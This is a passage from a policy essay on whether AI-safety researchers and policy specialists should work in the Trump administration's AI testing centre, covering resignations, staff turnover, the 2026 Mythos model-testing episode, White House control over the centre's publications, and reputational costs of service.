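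Neither of the two directors who have resigned from the centre publicly blamed any of this. Elizabeth Kelly left with little comment, according to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*, and the Commerce Department apparently gave no reason when it confirmed Chris Fall's departure (PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*).

Two people who did cite conscience when they resigned worked for AI companies. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI's robotics team on "principle" after the company agreed to put its models on secure Defense Department systems, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Alex Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, describes campaigning for months inside the company against a military contract that put no restrictions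 on weapons or mass surveillance. He left when the campaign failed, and wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he could no longer stay "in good conscience". A researcher who turns down the government and joins an AI company may therefore still end up supplying the government, with less say over how it uses the technology.

### Alexander's replies

Scott Alexander's *Support Your Local Collaborator* considers the objection that improving an administration's policies helps it win elections. Alexander replies that voters know so little about policy, and are so polarised, that it hardly affects how they vote. Trump's approval rating had not moved two weeks into his war on Iran, so Alexander argues that a flu vaccine won't move it either, especially one that will probably not be available until after the 2028 election. Yet the vaccine could save tens of thousands of lives. Alexander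 makes an exception for matters such as public relations, which sway votes far more than they affect people's lives. He thinks it might be worth letting the administration fail at those.

This is fairly convincing as an answer about elections. Hardly anyone will vote for a Republican because the centre found a weakness in a chatbot. But AI is a bigger public issue than one vaccine. 80,000 Hours cites a poll in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and a president who appeared to have fixed that might get some credit. Still, people who tell a pollster they want more regulation may vote on other issues.

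The reply is much weaker where the work itself adds to the power of the state. Unlike a flu vaccine, AI might give the president new means of controlling people, and the administration has already shown that it will put pressure on a company that refuses its demands. In March 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred its products from defence contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans (CAIS's *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*). An official who makes the government better at obtaining and using frontier models may strengthen its position in the next such dispute, even if voters never hear about that official's work.

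Safety policy can have the same effect. Ball called Trump's 2026 order, which introduced a 30-day review period for new models, a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration. But he also thought it was a mistake because it prepared the way for licensing models, and he objected that the administration was classifying the details of the voluntary review. Dave Kasten, another policy specialist quoted in Transformer, considered the review period a reasonable compromise. A review could keep a dangerous model off the market, but it could also let a president reward friendly companies and punish others. An official who designs such a review has to consider who will run it, which matters much less to a biologist who reports that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

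Alexander's other reply is to people who think serving a bad government stains the soul even if it improves things. He takes this seriously, but says he puts less social pressure on people over such decisions. He thinks that if someone chooses to serve, outsiders should leave them alone and let them do good work.

That is reasonable advice for outsiders deciding whether to be rude, but it doesn't help the employee who wrote to Samuel asking what to do. It also treats the stain as a private matter, whereas Luban worries about making wrongdoing look normal to everyone else in the office.

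Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) is more useful to someone deciding. Utilitarians sometimes call it self-indulgent to put one's own moral purity ahead of results. The philosopher Bernard Williams replied that good people have deep commitments, and that being faithful to them sometimes means resigning. The post suggests asking whether one is actually being ordered to do wrong, what one could block or report by staying, and whether things are likely to improve soon. It also recommends deciding in advance which lines one will not cross. Luban's first risk explains why the timing matters. If a scientist waits until she has been in the job for two years to decide whether she would resign over a superior altering her results, she may be relying on her colleagues' judgement instead of her own.

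### What else the same person could do

None of these scruples is needed to conclude that someone should work elsewhere. The other job might simply be better.

A job in Congress is the closest substitute for a policy job in the executive branch. 80,000 Hours recommends committee staff posts because committee staff draft much of the legislation. The House Science Committee oversees NIST, and the appropriations committees control agency budgets, so a staffer on one of these committees could affect the centre's mandate or funding without working for the president. These jobs are also partisan, and staff for the minority party usually have less influence, but a Democrat can hold one without hiding their politics.

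State governments move faster than Washington, and fewer people compete for the jobs, but Congress or the White House could override what the states do. Think tanks offer more freedom to publish, though 80,000 Hours warned the employee who wrote to it in February 2025 that others leaving the government might be applying for the same jobs.

Even waiting for a government job can do harm if it means not donating. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* argues that for almost everyone, the direct effects of large donations strongly outweigh the harm to the donor's career.

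Jess Whittlestone advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she suggests that in the meantime people make better arguments to officials and the public, find policies that reduce AI risk while genuinely serving some other goal, and draft proposals for when interest returns, which could happen suddenly after an incident or a startling new capability.

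Whittlestone doesn't tell anyone to refuse office. One of her examples of a policy with wider appeal is building a government's ability to monitor AI, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, and that requires government staff. But much of what she proposes can be done outside government, and official interest in AI safety did return. By 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a growing number of Trump's officials shared the fears that his adviser David Sacks had attributed to a "doomer industrial complex" and dismissed. Someone who had spent 2025 at a think tank writing a plan for testing dangerous models would by then have had receptive officials to send it to.

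Generalists therefore give up the most by serving, since they can write about policy in many places. Someone whose skill is testing unreleased models gives up less, because a think tank usually can't get access to those models. That person's main alternative is an AI company, which can offer better access and more money but may not let them tell the public what they find. The government may not let them do so either, now that the centre has stopped publishing.

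## What happened to the people, the centre and the policy

In early 2025, people on both sides of the debate had to guess whether the administration would keep the safety-minded people it had inherited, listen to them, or let them report what they found. By late 2026 there was evidence on all three questions, though much of it came from a few cases and from anonymous officials.

### Getting a job and keeping it

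The largest loss of AI expertise had little to do with AI safety. In its last 18 months, the Biden administration persuaded more than 200 AI specialists to work for the government. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, TIME, April 2025) reported that most of them had left. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped to hire about 250, estimated that a tenth of those, about 25 people, remained. Her estimate doesn't separate the people DOGE dismissed from those who resigned, as she did after 23 days under Trump.

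These specialists had been shortening waits at Social Security, simplifying tax filing and helping veterans track their medical care. DOGE dismissed many of them in its general purge of people on probation or fixed-term contracts, and others when it absorbed one technology office and closed another. In the same month, Trump's budget director was telling agencies to recruit people with this kind of experience. The specialists' opinions about AI probably had nothing to do with their dismissal, but a safety researcher on the same sort of contract would have been just as easy to dismiss.

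The centre's own researchers did better, surviving the dismissals of March 2025. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that they were still testing frontier models as they had under Biden. Their head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Christiano had joined in 2024 and kept a senior technical post through the first 18 months of Trump's term, although he is very open, for a federal employee, about his worries about AI.

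Specialists in biological threats fared worse elsewhere in government. Former experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the administration had closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and broken up parts of two other agencies that dealt with such threats. A biologist who wants to work on AI and pathogens may therefore have more job security at the centre than in a dedicated biosecurity office.

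The director's job has been much less secure. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and was known for research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. He left within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Unnamed officials also complained that nobody had told them about the appointment, according to *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026).

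Mitchell (2026) gives a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Mitchell's sources said that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else, and a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer reports that Burns was four days into the job. Both accounts could be true, since a new director would probably still be onboarding on the fourth day.

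Either way, Burns's concern about AI risk did not stop the department from choosing him. The problem seems to have been that he had worked at Anthropic. Anthropic employs many of the people best qualified to test frontier models, so the same objection could keep them out too.

The job went instead to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for weeks. In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick why the White House had ousted Burns and Fall (Khanna 2026). There is good evidence that it ousted Burns, but very little that it ousted Fall. The Commerce Department promised a new director within weeks, but in November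 Raman was still filling in.

Fall's resignation is weak evidence about how safety-minded people fare, since he wasn't known as one, but it does suggest that the post is precarious for anyone. Judging how the rest of the staff have fared would require knowing how many of the researchers employed in January 2025 are still there, why the others left, whether the rest of NIST lost people at the same rate, and who applied and was turned down. The public reporting contains none of these numbers. The Associated Press mentions "departures" without counting them.

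### Mythos and the return of testing

In the spring of 2026 the administration took up an idea it had mocked a year earlier, that the government should examine powerful models before release. The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the White House opposed the company's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer. In early May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models before release. The centre announced that it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that new models should have to be proven safe "just like an FDA drug", Goldman reported.

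Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

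Later that month the Commerce Department went much further and barred Anthropic from offering its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to users abroad, as Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes. Anthropic took the models offline, and they came back around the start of July.

Someone who stayed at the centre through 2025 could take some credit for the May agreements. When officials suddenly wanted models tested, they already had an office with experienced staff and working relationships with the companies. If everyone had resigned in February 2025, the government would have had to build one during a crisis or leave the work to agencies that knew less about AI.

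But the staff had been testing models for more than a year without changing the minds of the people at the top. The new factor in April was Mythos, which Hassett himself gave as the reason for the new policy. It may also have helped that David Sacks, who had dismissed fears about AI more loudly than anyone, had left his White House job by then, though he continued to lobby from outside.

So alarm at Mythos probably explains why the policy changed and when, and the centre's staff partly explain why the government could act on it so quickly. They are only part of the explanation because the June order gave the cyber tests to other agencies, and the NSA would presumably have tested Mythos even if the centre had closed. It is less clear who would have tested models for help with biological weapons or for signs of escaping human control. The senator's account of the order doesn't mention those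 tests.

The dispute with Anthropic is the least encouraging episode for people hoping to influence policy through good technical work. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Transformer concluded that the centre's tests had little effect on the decision, which came from a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* lists similar people. It mentions Fall as the person holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated at the G7 summit.

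Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the breakdown largely to personality clashes. Anthropic annoyed the White House by publicly dismissing a report from Amazon about the models' safety and then enlisting a security expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". Testers at the centre could have done little about these clashes.

The technical staff mattered more once both sides wanted to resolve the dispute. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) says that Commerce's teams led the discussions on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The NSA, the Treasury and two White House offices also took part. Experts seem to have helped set the terms on which the models could return, but to have had little say in whether they went offline.

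Dean Ball's experience was very different. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave just after leaving the White House in the summer of 2025, he said that his office controlled no budget and could not give agencies orders. But it was responsible for writing the AI Action Plan, and Ball "held the pen" for most of the drafting. When agencies asked for conflicting changes, he chose between them. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks and delay. By late April the draft was about 75% similar to the plan Trump released in July.

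Ball found that job titles hardly mattered below the most senior rank. Officials, many of whom had no settled views on AI, wanted people in the room who could give them useful advice about it immediately. That left little time for research, and Ball had done most of his before he was hired. He advises people to arrive with their ideas "fully baked".

The Action Plan is the best documented case of an insider shaping the administration's AI policy, although Ball is describing his own importance. It includes a section on frontier risks that a different author might have left out. Ball was also working in unusually good conditions. The president wanted American dominance in AI and left the details to others, whereas by June 2026 several cabinet members had strong opinions about Anthropic. An adviser with a finished draft can accomplish much more before her superiors have made up their minds than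 afterwards.

There were still limits. Before hiring anyone, White House personnel staff checked whether the applicant could predict Trump's position on a question Trump had never considered and argue for it convincingly. The finished plan could only make recommendations. Ball left before agencies had carried out much of it, because he thought that work needed someone with better agency connections.

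Dated records of who briefed whom would help to separate the staff's effect from that of Mythos. The staff deserve some credit for the alarm if they had been warning Bessent or Hassett about cyberattacks before Anthropic announced the model, but much less if those officials first heard about the danger from Anthropic or from worried banks. It would also help to know whether any of the centre's 40 evaluations led a company to delay a model or fix a fault. Transformer found that the documents accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by the UK's AI Security Institute and none by the American centre.

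### Who controls the centre's findings

The UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November 2026. Transformer's figure for 2026 is $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Either sum is tiny for an office meant to examine the products of some of the world's richest companies. A bill in the House Science Committee would raise the annual budget to $20 million and write the centre's duties into law, which would make the centre harder for a president to abolish.

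Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior officials from the centre were to move to the White House and work under Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had apparently invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the White House was not simply taking staff from his department.

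Critics fear that officials close to the president will soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to decision-makers. The dispute over Anthropic gives this second view some support, because the centre was independent of the White House in June and almost nobody listened to it. A scientist who can easily talk to Cairncross may do more good than one who sends careful reports to a department that ignores them.

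However, it is not clear how much power the administration's AI officials have. In October Trump put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI), but Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. In September Trump had asked the AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. Influence that depends on a few people's goodwill can also disappear when one of them leaves, as it did for Sacks's allies.

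The strongest evidence of political control is the restriction on publishing. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish again, and Khanna, a Democrat, also raised the matter.

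The Associated Press overstates the change when it says that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST lists several publications since the pause, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and guidance on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. A draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, including possibly harmful ones, is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. So a scientist at the centre can still publish methods and unfavourable findings about a Chinese company. The list contains no assessment of a new American model from the same months.

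An administration would produce a list like this if it wanted to protect American companies, but also if it worried about giving attackers a guide to the weaknesses of the most capable models, most of which are American. Neither motive explains why the centre has also reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, work that the AI Action Plan had specifically asked for.

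Nobody has produced an example of a finding that officials altered. An inspector general could look for one by comparing what the testers wrote with what reached the White House and the public. Failing that, it would be informative if the centre published a damaging report on a model from an American company that the president likes. The optimists' view is easier to check. If closeness to the White House brings prominence, the centre should have a permanent director and a larger budget within a year or so, and its results should visibly affect a decision about a model's release.

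### Reputations afterwards

There are very few cases from which to judge whether serving under Trump damages a person's credibility. Ball's is the only one with much of a public record. Statecraft's interviewer introduced him as one of the clearest thinkers about the near future, and journalists still sought his opinion in 2026. He told Statecraft that he felt "great" about his earlier argument that Republicans would take AI safety seriously. But Ball agreed with much of the administration's agenda before he joined, and he served for only a few months.

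Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, went on to run "beneficial deployments" at Anthropic. Goldman suggests that hiring former Biden officials may have hurt the company's relations with Trump's technology advisers. The Daily Beast described Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, as Biden staff who had found a new place from which to fight Trump. Kelly served only about two weeks under Trump, so her case is almost no evidence about the downsides of working for him, but it does show how quickly someone in a technical job can be labelled partisan.

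The label can also last for years. Jason Matheny left the Biden White House in June 2022. Almost four years later, in April 2026, the Washington Examiner used documents obtained under freedom of information law to report that he had brought in staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, an arrangement some people called a conflict of interest. If Democrats remember for as long, people who work for Trump now may not find out how it hurt them until the 2030s.

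These people are also all prominent. A more common case is an engineer who spends two years testing models at the centre, then moves to a university and probably never appears in the Daily Beast. An experiment could measure the effect better than anecdotes can. Researchers could give congressional staff of both parties the same briefing on AI risk, vary only whether its author had worked for Biden, for Trump or for neither, and ask how much they trusted it.
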